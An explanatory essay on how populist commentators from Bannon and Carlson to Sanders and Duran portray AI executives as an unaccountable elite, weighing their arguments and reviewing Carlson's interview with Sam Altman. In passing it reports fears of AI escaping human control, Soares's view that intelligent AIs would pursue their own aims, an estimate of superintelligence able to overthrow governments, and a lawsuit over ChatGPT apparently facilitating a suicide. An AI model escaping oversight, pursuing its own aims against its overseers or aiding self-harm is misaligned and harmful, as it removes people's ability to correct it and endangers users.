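# AI company leaders portrayed as unaccountable elites seeking godlike power

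## The companies, the media outlets and the meaning of populism

In January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon told NPR that Silicon Valley's billionaires were "oligarchs" who did not believe in self-government, and he called their outlook "techno-feudalism" (Inskeep, 2025, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*). His charge raises the question of whether the heads of the big technology companies are becoming a ruling class, with power over people who never gave it to them and cannot take it back.

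Bannon was speaking then about technology billionaires in general. In September 2026 he spoke about AI in particular, at an event in Washington where Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, also appeared. Both men warned that AI companies had amassed vast power at the expense of human interests, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Sanders wanted Congress to act, but Bannon preferred executive action by Trump because he expected legislation to take too long. Their shared claim, that AI executives are an unelected class gaining power over everyone else, might be called the elite-power message.

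### The executives and their companies

The portrayal centers on six men. Five lead, or until recently led, a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The sixth, Jensen Huang, spent 33 years building NVIDIA, whose chips much of the industry uses to train and run those models.

Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, suggested at an Amazon conference at the start of December 2026 that people might not be ready for what comes next in AI (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). A month earlier, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

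Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. At the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

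Elon Musk's SpaceX set the previous record in June 2026, when it raised about $75 billion. By November it was worth close to $1.95 trillion. SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite business, but it also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, so its valuation is a poor guide to what investors think of Musk's AI work alone. Musk also co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with Altman. He controls the social network X and runs the carmaker Tesla.

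Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own AI models. Meta reports that more than three billion people use at least one of its services each day.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and passed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and whom the critics name much less often. Google DeepMind's Gemini models had more than 950 million monthly users at the time of the change,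 according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

Huang has gone further than Hassabis. On November 12, 2026, NVIDIA announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily, and the board appointed its first chair. NVIDIA thanked Huang in the announcement but gave no reason for his departure. A week later, the company was worth $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' figures.

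These enormous sums reflect what investors expect to earn, and they can change quickly. Anthropic's value reached $2.01 trillion around noon on its first day of trading and ended the day about $260 billion lower. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in late October 2026 after disappointing earnings made shareholders doubt its spending on AI, as Miller (2026) reported in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*. A high share price lets a company raise money cheaply for data centers, researchers and lobbyists, but it does not by itself show how much the chief executive can do without permission.

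### The outlets and hosts

Bannon makes his case mainly on *War Room*, a live video program that he hosts from a studio in his Washington home. It airs on the conservative channel Real America's Voice. In early 2025, according to Inskeep, he was producing four hours of it each weekday and two on Saturday. Joe Allen, the program's technology editor, covers AI for it. In his book *Dark Aeon* (2023), he attacks transhumanism, the project of using technology to remake or surpass the human body and mind.

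Tucker Carlson drew about three million viewers a night on Fox News until the network dropped him in April 2023. He now publishes long interviews online as *The Tucker Carlson Show*, and he interviewed Altman in September 2025. Breitbart News is a right-wing news site that Bannon chaired before and after his time in the White House. Blaze Media runs a news site, video shows and podcasts, and grew partly out of a network that the radio host Glenn Beck founded.

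On the left, the best-known British example is Novara Media, a socialist outlet that started in 2011 and relies largely on donations from supporters. Its American counterparts include *The Nerd Reich*, Gil Duran's newsletter and podcast about the politics of Silicon Valley. In *Will Democrats bail out the billionaires?*, Duran (2026) asked whether the party would "crush tech billionaire fantasies of world domination." Amy Goodman of the news program *Democracy Now!* interviewed Jacob Silverman on the subject; his book *Gilded Rage* is about the same billionaires. The website Truthout ran Goodman's interview (2026) as *A Radicalized Right-Wing Silicon Valley Is Shaping Trump’s AI Policies*.

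It is hard to establish how many people all this reaches. Nielsen measures television audiences uniformly, so Carlson's old figure is usable. Podcast downloads, video views and website visits measure different things, and the numbers mostly come from the outlets themselves. Bannon's 22 hours of broadcasting a week don't indicate how many people listen.

### What makes a charge populist

Many political scientists start from the definition of populism in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), by the Dutch scholar Cas Mudde. In his account, populists see society as morally divided into two camps, the "pure people" and the "corrupt elite," and treat each camp as a unified group with a single interest. They also believe politics should carry out the general will of the people. Because the division is moral, a customer's complaint that a software company charges too much is not populist by itself, but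 it becomes populist if she adds that the company's owners belong to a class that has betrayed ordinary people.

Mudde calls populism a "thin-centered" ideology because it implies no view on issues such as taxes, borders or data centers. Populists therefore combine it with a fuller ideology, such as nationalism or socialism. This explains why outlets describe roughly the same elite of AI executives but link it to different parties. Bannon told Inskeep that the Democratic Party and Wall Street had created the Silicon Valley oligarchs, who went over to Trump only when they saw he was winning. Truthout's headline puts the same people on the radical right, and Duran suspects leading Democrats of protecting them.

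Mudde contrasts populism with two opposing positions, elitism and pluralism. Elitists accept the division into two camps but consider the few wise and the many dangerous. Pluralists reject the division. They see only many groups whose interests partly conflict, here including chip makers, nurses, parents, shareholders and soldiers, and they think good politics consists of bargains among them. A pluralist can still think OpenAI has too much power, just as a competition lawyer can want to break up a monopoly without believing that the people have one will.

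American political reporters use the word "populist" more loosely. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, told Bannon on *War Room* in January 2026 that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development. She contrasted it with a populist coalition that cared about jobs and manufacturing, a national security coalition that feared Chinese influence, and a pro-family coalition alarmed by suicides and fake pornography. The people Mitchell calls populists could hold their views about jobs without believing that a corrupt elite is to blame. Similarly, parents' complaints that a particular chatbot caused a particular harm don't depend on its maker's attitude to democracy.

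So the label describes the form of an argument, in which a crooked elite wrongs the people, and such arguments have turned out both true and false. For decades critics of the tobacco industry said that rich executives were knowingly deceiving the public about cigarettes. In 2006, after a long trial, an American federal court found, based largely on internal company documents, that the companies had done so. Inskeep noted that a continuing theme of Bannon's *War Room* was the claim that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen from the voters. Its guests included the pillow manufacturer Mike Lindell, who had promised proof for years. That claim failed for lack of evidence, and courts threw it out in dozens of lawsuits.

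Part of the elite-power message cannot be tested this way. No document could show that "the people" have a single will, or that everyone in a group of executives is corrupt because they belong to it. But the message also contains factual claims about who owns what, who can dismiss whom and what the executives have said they want. Those claims can be checked, and a listener's opinion of Bannon should not affect the result.

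### Superintelligence, alignment and human control

In August 2026, Hassabis told his staff he believed AGI was close, Nolan reported. People in the industry usually use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can match humans at most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including physics, persuasion and military planning. Much of the talk of godlike power refers to superintelligence, since whoever could direct it would have something like a workforce of tireless experts who never resign or leak information.

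Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its designers, its users or society intend. Those parties can disagree. If a chief executive asks an AI system for a plan to hide a safety problem from inspectors and it writes a good one, it is aligned with its user but badly misaligned with society. Researchers who say they want to "solve alignment" often mean the narrower task of getting a system to reliably pursue any intended goal, which would not settle whose goal it pursues.

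Human control means that people can correct an AI system, overrule it or shut it down, whatever its goals are. It differs from alignment, which concerns the goals themselves. The term does not specify which people have this ability. If only one executive could switch a system off, the system would be under human control, but that executive would control everyone who depended on it.

These definitions matter because the phrase "machines that will rule us" covers two different fears. One is that AI will escape its makers, in which case the executives lose power along with everybody else. The other is that AI will obey the executives perfectly and make them dangerous. Speakers often voice both. Shepard and Birnbaum wrote that the Washington event in September took place amid warnings from Silicon Valley researchers that the most advanced systems were increasingly likely to slip out of human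 control, and the speakers there also complained about the power of the companies. The two fears are compatible, since a company might be powerful for years and then lose control of what it had built. But better technical control over AI, which addresses the fear of escape, could make the fear of obedient machines worse if only the company's leaders hold that control.

### Unelected, unaccountable and power-seeking

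The elite-power message usually arrives as one accusation, though it contains at least three.

AI executives such as Altman and Amodei are unelected, but so are the heads of carmakers, newspaper editors, federal judges and Steve Bannon. Democracies leave a great deal of power with unelected people. The accusation has force only if decisions about advanced AI are the kind the public should make, like going to war, rather than the kind companies normally make, like building a new engine. Unelected people can still take part in elections. According to ABC News, Musk spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterms and afterwards regretted it.

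The claim that the executives are unaccountable is harder to establish. Developer accountability is the means by which others can learn what an AI company does, demand reasons for it, and impose consequences. A company may be highly accountable to one group and barely accountable to another. Alphabet's shareholders imposed a severe consequence in October 2026 by selling their shares, but they did so over money, and nothing suggests that they would have sold over a model that was unsafe but profitable. Senators questioned Huang under oath in the weeks after he left NVIDIA, in a session that Duran enjoyed describing as a roasting. Questioning under oath lets lawmakers demand reasons, but consequences may not follow. Duran himself worried that Democrats would talk tough and then let the billionaires off.

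The accusation that the executives seek to rule is about their motives. Duran's phrase about fantasies of world domination is an accusation of this kind, as is much of the language of gods and feudal lords. Shepard and Birnbaum attributed to Sanders and Bannon a warning that AI companies have amassed vast power. That warning is about how much power the companies have, and it could be true even if the people running them never wanted any. Motives are the hardest of the three to prove, because a person who wants to rule and a person who wants to cure diseases with a very powerful machine would do many of the same things over the next few years.

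In his NPR interview, Bannon described the oligarchs as men with a concentration of wealth and power, then said that Trump's movement had broken them and that Musk had very little power with Trump. Inskeep asked why Musk was dangerous in that case. Bannon's statements are consistent if the billionaires have great power over markets and public debate but much less over the president. He would then be using "oligarch" for two kinds of power, and evidence that someone has one kind doesn't show that they have the other.

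Either accusation can also be false while the other is true. A chief executive with no ambition to rule could still make a disastrous decision that nobody could stop, while an ambitious one might find that his board, his investors, a court or his own engineers could always block him.

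## The populist case against AI executives as an unelected ruling class

### Bannon and the "oligarchs"

Bannon's quarrel with the technology billionaires came to a head over immigration. In late December 2024, Musk wrote on X that he would "go to war" over H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. Bannon, who opposed the visas as unfair to American-born workers, called Musk "evil." In a January interview with Inskeep, Bannon divided the country's oligarchs into the "lords of easy money" on Wall Street and the men who ran "the apartheid state of Silicon Valley." Joe Biden had also used the word oligarchs in his farewell address that week.

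Bannon attributed Musk's power to two "tactical nuclear weapons of modern politics," unlimited cash and a social media platform. He also praised Musk for backing Trump's 2024 campaign and for planning to cut the federal bureaucracy. At that point Bannon objected less to a billionaire having such power than to his using it against the wrong target, which is a weak position for someone defending self-government.

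AI soon became central to Bannon's case. In June 2025 Salon quoted a *War Room* episode in which he spoke of the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and named Amodei, Musk and Altman. He said they were bringing about the most radical transformation in human history and were "the most irresponsible people" to do it. In his account, they wanted money, power and eternal life, the last because they rejected the beliefs of the "Judeo-Christian West." Joe Allen told Salon that Bannon did not mean the horsemen literally. Allen thought Bannon was much more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

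By the autumn Bannon was mocking the same people. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, transcribed his remarks from the November 6 episode of *War Room* in *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025). Bannon complained about "a new aristocracy for MAGA" made up of "boy geniuses" who had never accomplished anything. He said they were out of control and that the country had bet its economy on them. He considered them totally incompetent outside "a very narrow area of tech."

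Bannon's remarks that AI executives are transforming the human species and that they have accomplished nothing seem to conflict, but they are consistent if he means that the talent for building a powerful machine is different from the judgment needed to decide what a country should do with it. That argument is better than the one about eternal life because it doesn't depend on guessing what the executives secretly want.

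He put the point most plainly in December 2025, in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) a few days after AmFest, a conference of the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA. He dismissed the feud over Israel that was then splitting American conservatives as "high school cafeteria" stuff and called AI "the central issue of our time." For him, the question was "Who controls the country?", and the answer would be either the "tech bros" or the American people. He added that "we are summoning the demon," a phrase that, as Salon noted, Musk had used about AI in 2014. Much of the populist case similarly uses the executives' own warnings as evidence against them.

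spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), a long essay by the American columnist Joel Kotkin for the British online magazine, defends Bannon's term "techno-feudalism" more fully. A feudal lord owned the land that other people had to live and work on, and a king could not easily command the lords whose soldiers he needed. Kotkin likens today's technology companies to the barons who faced King John at Runnymede in 1215, with Trump as the king. He thinks the industry's leaders held the real power when they dined with Trump and Xi Jinping, and that the press was wrong to report the dinner as oligarchs paying homage to politicians.

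As evidence, he notes that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy, Canada or Brazil. This is a poor comparison because a company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while the usual figure for a country is what it produces in a single year. Apple also lacks Italy's power to tax, imprison and conscript people.

### Carlson's conversation with Nate Soares

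Carlson made the same claim about power in a September 2026 interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The exchange comes about half an hour into the recording on YouTube. *¿Cuán poderosa es la oligarquía tecnológica de la IA?* (2026), the written account by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, translates both men into Spanish, so their exact English wording is uncertain.

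Carlson said that the AI companies were more powerful than the government. Soares agreed only in a certain sense. He thought the companies increasingly had that kind of power because people did not really understand what they were doing. He then discussed the hardest hacking attacks, which break into a device without its owner clicking on a link or downloading anything. Soares estimated that in January 2026 only Israel's Mossad and the American National Security Agency could do this to almost any target. By March, he said, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could do it too. He acknowledged that he had no security clearance and did not know the exact numbers.

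The estimate is hard to check because intelligence agencies keep such abilities secret. Even if it was accurate, Soares was describing an ability to do damage. The NSA could break into phones long before Claude could, and it still depends on Congress for its budget. To be more powerful than a government, a company would have to defy the government's orders or give orders of its own.

Soares also made a different argument from his host's. He told Carlson that truly intelligent AIs would have and pursue their own aims, according to RT en Español's *Cómo la superinteligencia podría destruir el planeta* (2026). If so, the companies' owners would not rule for long. He has made this argument to audiences across the political spectrum. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast in September 2025, he discussed extinction and a worldwide freeze on the technology. In The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*,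 he argued that building machines smarter than any human would probably end humanity. Eight days before RT's reports on the Carlson interview, he was the guest on *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026), a liberal podcast episode from Crooked Media.

RT en Español's *Experto explica a Tucker Carlson por qué hay tanto empeño en crear* (2026) reports that Soares told Carlson many of the people behind AI hope to make the world much better, and did not describe the executives as would-be tyrants. He said they want to cure cancer and then do something bigger, such as cure aging. Revenue from today's models, he said, pays for ever larger data centers, which bring the next models closer. Bannon also says the executives want a cure for aging, which he calls eternal life, but he presents it as something they want for themselves rather than a benefit they hope to bring to the world.

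The claim that AI could overpower the state has serious defenders, but they describe it as a future risk. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That estimate is alarming, but it also implies that no such system existed in November 2026, two months after Carlson had described the companies' supremacy as a fact.

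Carlson went further on October 30, in a monologue about data centers that *Tucker Carlson Goes on Wild Rant Against Data Centers* (Kaloi, 2026) called "fairly unhinged." He compared a data center to a prison whose future inmates have to pay for its construction. The money would go to "the billionaire class," he said, while ordinary people lost their jobs and all "human autonomy" and could at best hope for a government check. He thought the check would ruin them, because he believed welfare and inherited fortunes ruin people. He said the companies no longer bothered to disguise this, perhaps because the technology had made them confident. With enough surveillance cameras and powerful enough AI, he said, "your consent won't be necessary." He also asked whether he should overthrow the government.

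Carlson's monologue exaggerates for effect by attributing to AI companies a promise of prison that none has made. But one of its ideas deserves to be taken seriously. Governments have usually needed the cooperation of the people they govern, if only because they could not watch and coerce everyone at once. If machines could do both, the public's refusal to cooperate would matter much less.

### The argument step by step

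Taken together, these statements make up an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody elected the heads of the AI companies.
2. They say that their product will surpass people at most work and replace many of them.
3. The public bears the costs, while the owners collect the gains.
4. The companies have bought influence over the state, which could otherwise stop them.
5. Therefore they rule the public without its consent.

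Critics are right that nobody elected AI executives, and at least one executive is uneasy about it. Amodei said he was "uncomfortable" with private companies building AI and suggested that the companies and the government should govern it together (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). He did not want the government to have sole control.

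The executives have also made the statements about replacing people that critics attribute to them. OpenAI's charter defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the companies were explicitly trying to build AI that was superhuman across the board and that, by their leaders' own statements, they felt they were a couple of years away.

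Not everyone who doubts them is a friend of the industry. The economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Salon that many of the warnings from AI companies were in effect marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money, gain status and persuade people. The Blaze article, written by the co-founder of an AI company, made a similar point about Amodei, arguing that a man who says his product can do all human work is telling investors that his potential market is every wage on earth. Acemoglu had, however, begun to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than he used to expect. The Blaze article said in early 2026 that the models were unlikely to take most jobs soon because they still needed so much supervision, but the co-founder's own company had already stopped hiring junior programmers. Models have improved a great deal since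 then.

If the predictions are only salesmanship, the executives look more like very successful promoters than future rulers. A critic can't easily claim both that AI is a fraud and that its owners will use it to dominate everyone. But a critic can argue that the executives are gaining money and political access now from a false belief in coming superintelligence, and Acemoglu's remarks support that argument.

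The critics' arguments about AI's use of resources mix their best evidence with their worst. Bannon often says that AI is draining the country's aquifers. The Blaze article, written for a conservative audience, called the water issue "essentially fake." By the estimates it used, all American data centers account for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption, and AI is only part of what they run. The article also described an error in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which put the water needs of a Google site in Chile at a thousand times those of a city with 88,000 residents. The correct figure was about 3 percent of the municipal system's water.

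Electricity is a more serious complaint. Data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4 percent of American consumption, and the Blaze article attributed about a fifth of that to AI. The typical household's bill rose from $114 a month in 2014 to $142 in 2024, but that was less than general inflation, and most of the increase came before the AI building boom. The forecasts are more worrying. One projection cited in the article has data centers using 426 terawatt-hours by 2030. Whether households pay for the new power plants and lines will depend on how state regulators divide the cost, so Carlson's claim that "you're gonna pay for it" could prove true in only some states.

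Plenty of evidence suggests that billionaires bought influence. They contributed millions to Trump's 2025 inauguration and sat behind him at the ceremony. He sided with Musk against Bannon in the visa dispute. In spring 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's most vocal supporters in Congress, voted for the bill, then called the provision a "poison pill" and told Salon it was "not what President Trump ran on." But the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, which is hard to explain if the companies controlled Congress. Bannon also told Inskeep that the donors were not buying influence and that Trump was displaying them as trophies.

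A deeper difficulty is that the critics disagree about what the companies want from the government. Kotkin writes that Trump's call for light supervision of AI pleases most of the oligarchs. *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026), published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, describes the leaders of the frontier companies asking Washington to regulate and slow down their industry. It says that Democrats support them and that Trump is right not to be persuaded. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) treats such requests as the corruption itself, accusing Anthropic of a years-long campaign to amplify fear of AI and rig the industry's rules in its own favor.

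In this view, an executive who opposes regulation is buying impunity, and one who asks for it is writing rules to crush competitors. Either charge could be true of a particular company, but if every position counts as proof of corruption, the accusation can't be tested. To establish it, a critic should name the rule, show that the company pushed for it, and show that it helps the company at the public's expense. The Senate vote and the visa decision are the right kind of evidence, even though they support opposite conclusions.

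### From influence to rule

All four premises are mainly factual, although calling influence "bought" already implies a judgment about it. The conclusion also depends on a moral premise, which the critics seldom state, that decisions of this kind require the public's consent. Without that premise, the argument would also make a ruling class of executives in many older industries. Carmakers automated their factories, coal companies left the public to bear the harm from polluted air, and both lobbied hard. People had good reason to be angry about that, but few would have said that these companies ruled the United States.

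The best reply is that AI could remove the leverage ordinary people have over the powerful. Amodei makes this argument himself. In remarks quoted in the Blaze article, he said that democracy's balance of power depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value." Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and a government that impoverishes its taxpayers goes broke. The head of a car company depends on tens of thousands of workers, but would need very few of them if the company owned machines that could do all their jobs. Altman told Carlson in 2025 that he used to worry much more about AI concentrating power, according to The Singju Post's transcript, so the idea is familiar inside the companies too.

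A second reply concerns danger rather than work. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people." This objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on whether the companies have corrupted Congress. A person who stores explosives in an apartment building has wronged the neighbors even if he means well and nothing goes off. If the builders of a technology think it has a real chance of killing everyone, the whole population is in the neighbors' position. Democracies already require the makers of reactors and new drugs to get permission from public authorities first, and most people don't consider that populist.

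Both replies are good, but they support a more modest conclusion than Carlson's. The argument from leverage is about what would happen if AI came to do most work. As long as the companies still depend on engineers, electricians, customers and permits, many people can obstruct them. The argument from danger shows that the companies may be imposing a risk they have no right to impose. That would be a serious wrong, but it is not the same as governing. The evidence so far shows that a few unelected people are making decisions that could later put them, or their machines, beyond anyone's control. Concluding from this that they rule is the weakest step in the argument.

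Calling these men a "class" also needs justification. The Blaze article complained that left and right group Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen together as "tech oligarchs," although several of them feud bitterly in public and Thiel and Andreessen regard themselves as opponents of Big Tech. Kotkin, who does believe in the oligarchy, reports that employees of leading AI companies gave Democrats about $2 million in 2026, almost ten times what they gave Republicans. He also quotes Jim Wunderman, the former head of a San Francisco business association, who said that chief executives go along with such politics because they "fear their employees." Feuds do not disprove the charge, since medieval barons fought each other constantly and were still a ruling class. But a plan to rule jointly would require much more cooperation than these men have shown.

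### The left-wing version

Left-wing critics name many of the same men and often sound like Bannon. Sanders spent much of 2025 on a speaking tour called "Fighting Oligarchy." That October, his staff on the Senate labor committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff used ChatGPT to help produce the estimate, so it is a better guide to Sanders's priorities than to future job losses.

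In *Beware*, Jim Hightower (2026), a Texas writer and radio commentator who calls his politics true populism, asks when "We The People" elected Musk, Jeff Bezos, Zuckerberg, Altman and Huang to decide humanity's future. He writes that anyone who wants to see the society these men have in mind should visit an Amazon warehouse. He accuses their companies of putting corporate property rights above all human rights and of sending lobbyists to outlaw public interference with AI. In his account, people who have worked for technology billionaires already know what it is like to be ruled by them, and superintelligence would extend that rule beyond the workplace.

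Gil Duran extends the argument to all billionaires. "We can have billionaires or we can have democracy," he told the Truthout podcast host Kelly Hayes. "We cannot have both." On this view, the source of a fortune hardly matters, so Duran doesn't have to explain why AI executives are special. But Sweden has more billionaires per head than the United States by most counts, and it is still a democracy. Duran would need to argue that some further condition, such as weak limits on campaign spending, lets billionaires rule.

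The critics also disagree about religion. Bannon considers the executives dangerous partly because they have abandoned the Judeo-Christian tradition, and *War Room* presents their lack of religion as the reason they hunger for power. Hayes (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, instead describes a conversation with Duran about "Christian cosplay," in which billionaires such as Thiel use traditional Christian ideas to disguise their pursuit of power through "AI-first, corporate fiefdoms."

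Some critics on the left reject the premise about superintelligence. *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026) is a reply to Soares from the AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project, a professors' group in North Carolina. It argues that stories about AIs making themselves smarter rely on general intelligence, the single capacity that IQ tests are supposed to measure, and calls both the concept and the tests "unrigorous fictions" that survive largely because of the eugenics movement. This objection only partly succeeds, because a machine could come to outperform people at programming, persuasion and planning without a single capacity behind all three, and its owner would gain much the same power. Still, the essay shows that a person can want to restrain the AI companies without believing what they say about their product, whereas Torres takes the danger to be extreme.

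Bannon's and Hightower's versions of the populist case differ most clearly in what would satisfy each man. If an AI company hired only American citizens, kept its technology out of China, and was led by a devout Christian, that would remove several of Bannon's main complaints but none of Hightower's. If instead its workers owned the company, and half of them were immigrants and most were atheists, Hightower might be content, but Bannon would still ask who controls the country.

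## Tucker Carlson's interview with Sam Altman and other hostile interviews

Populist hosts usually attack AI executives in their absence, but Tucker Carlson put the accusations to Sam Altman in person in a 56-minute interview published on September 10, 2025. By then, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to Pirate Wires (2025), a publication friendly to the technology industry. Its writer thought Altman had walked into the "Lion's Den" because Carlson is a friend of Elon Musk, who was by then OpenAI's competitor and opponent in court.

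### Power for everybody or for a few

Carlson first asked whether ChatGPT was alive and whether Altman believed in God. He said he was asking because the technology seemed likely to become more powerful than people, which would give Altman "more power than any living person." Altman replied that he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a handful of people or companies, but now expected "a huge up leveling," in which everybody who embraced the technology would become much more capable. Carlson asked whether that meant no radical concentration of power. "It looks like not," Altman said, though he added that the trajectory could shift again.

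Altman changed his mind because huge numbers of people were already using chatbots to start businesses and produce new knowledge. Such use is evidence that many people have access to AI, but it doesn't show that they control it. OpenAI decides which models to sell, what to charge for them and what they refuse to do, and it can keep its best model for its own staff. AI could make everyone more capable and still widen the gap between the company and its customers. Carlson could have asked what would make Altman worry again, but he moved on to morality.

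At the start of the interview, Altman had also tried to calm fears about the machines themselves, saying that models "don't do anything unless you ask." That reassurance was soon out of date. By the time OpenAI published *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it had written rules for autonomous agents, which carry out tasks and fill in the details themselves. An agent still needs a first instruction, but it can then keep working without another.

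### Who chose ChatGPT's moral rules

Carlson pointed out that the world's books contradict each other, and that the Marquis de Sade has nothing in common with the Gospel of John. He asked how OpenAI decided which was better. Altman said that a model first learns from all of it, good and bad. The company then trains the model to answer some questions and refuse others, following a published set of rules called the Model Spec. When Carlson asked for the criteria behind the rules, Altman said OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and people who study the ethics of technology, but "at the end we had to make some decisions."

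Carlson asked for the names of the people who made these decisions. Altman refused to "dox our team" and said that "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me." He then called himself the one who "can overrule one of those decisions or our board," according to both The Singju Post's transcript and Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*. He probably meant that either he or the board could overrule the staff, but the words could also mean that he can overrule the board. Whether he can depends on how OpenAI is set up, which a transcript can't establish.

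In the most useful exchange of the interview, Altman accepted personal responsibility for the moral rules of a product with hundreds of millions of users. But Carlson never asked who could punish him for a bad decision or how. Carlson instead remarked that Altman was only 40 and asked whether he lay in bed thinking that the future of the world depended on his judgment.

In his answer, Altman described his power better than Carlson had. He said he lost the most sleep over very small decisions about how a model behaves, because each one affects hundreds of millions of conversations. A company may make such a change without the debate and vote that normally come with a law affecting so many people.

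Carlson then argued, wrongly, that until about 1945 people had always based their moral codes on a higher power, as Hammurabi did. Epicurus in ancient Greece and Jeremy Bentham in eighteenth-century England both built moral systems without divine commands. Hammurabi's appeal to the gods also gave Babylonians no way to overrule him. Carlson made a stronger point when Altman said that his own morals came from his family, community, school and religion. Carlson replied that the assumptions one man had absorbed growing up would then go out to billions of people.

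### A weighted average of humanity

Altman denied that he was imposing his own views and said ChatGPT allowed plenty of things he disagreed with. He said it should reflect "that weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view," starting with its users and eventually including everyone. Carlson asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage as strongly as most Africans do. "There's a version of that," Altman answered. He added that users should be free to disapprove of homosexuality without the AI telling them they were immoral or dumb.

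That is a rule of tolerance rather than an average, since it has the AI leave each user's considered beliefs alone. Many people around the world reject that kind of tolerance, so a true average of humanity's moral views might not include it.

Altman didn't say how he would weight the average either. Counting every person equally would give India and China about a third of the total weight, while counting only users would exclude roughly nine-tenths of humanity, based on Altman's estimate of how many people talk to ChatGPT. Some questions also have no midpoint, such as whether a chatbot should help with an abortion pill or a blasphemous cartoon.

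The discussion of suicide showed that some of ChatGPT's rules were unsettled. Carlson brought up a lawsuit over a suicide that ChatGPT appeared to have facilitated, and Altman agreed that ChatGPT's official position was that suicide is bad. Carlson replied that assisted dying is legal in Canada. Altman said that OpenAI respects the laws of different societies and that he could imagine ChatGPT telling a terminally ill adult there about the legal options, without advocating them. He sharply distinguished this from talking to a depressed young person, for whom he wanted stricter protection. A moment later he said he didn't think ChatGPT should be for or against things.

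Altman admitted that he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind, which was more honest than giving a rehearsed answer. Carlson later misdescribed him by saying he had approved of a machine that would "steer people toward suicide" if they were terminally ill. Even so, listeners had heard the man who could overrule ChatGPT's moral rules work out one of them during an interview. He based his reasoning on local law, protecting the vulnerable and neutrality, and never on what the average person thinks.

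### War, surveillance and "AI privilege"

When Carlson asked whether he would let governments use his technology to kill people, Altman said OpenAI would not build attack drones. He suspected that many people in the military asked ChatGPT for advice, and said "I don't know exactly how to feel about that." He compared himself to a maker of kitchen knives who knows that a few of them will be used to kill someone. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had announced a contract worth up to $200 million for OpenAI to develop prototypes, including some for warfighting. Carlson didn't mention the contract, so Altman could talk about soldiers as if they were ordinary customers.

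Carlson then said that everybody outside the building was terrified of AI as "a means of totalitarian control," and asked whether Altman worried about that. Altman answered that he wanted conversations with an AI to have the same legal privilege as those with a doctor or lawyer, whom governments generally cannot force to reveal what a patient or client said in confidence. He confirmed that the authorities could currently demand a user's conversations from OpenAI, and said he had just been in Washington arguing for the change.

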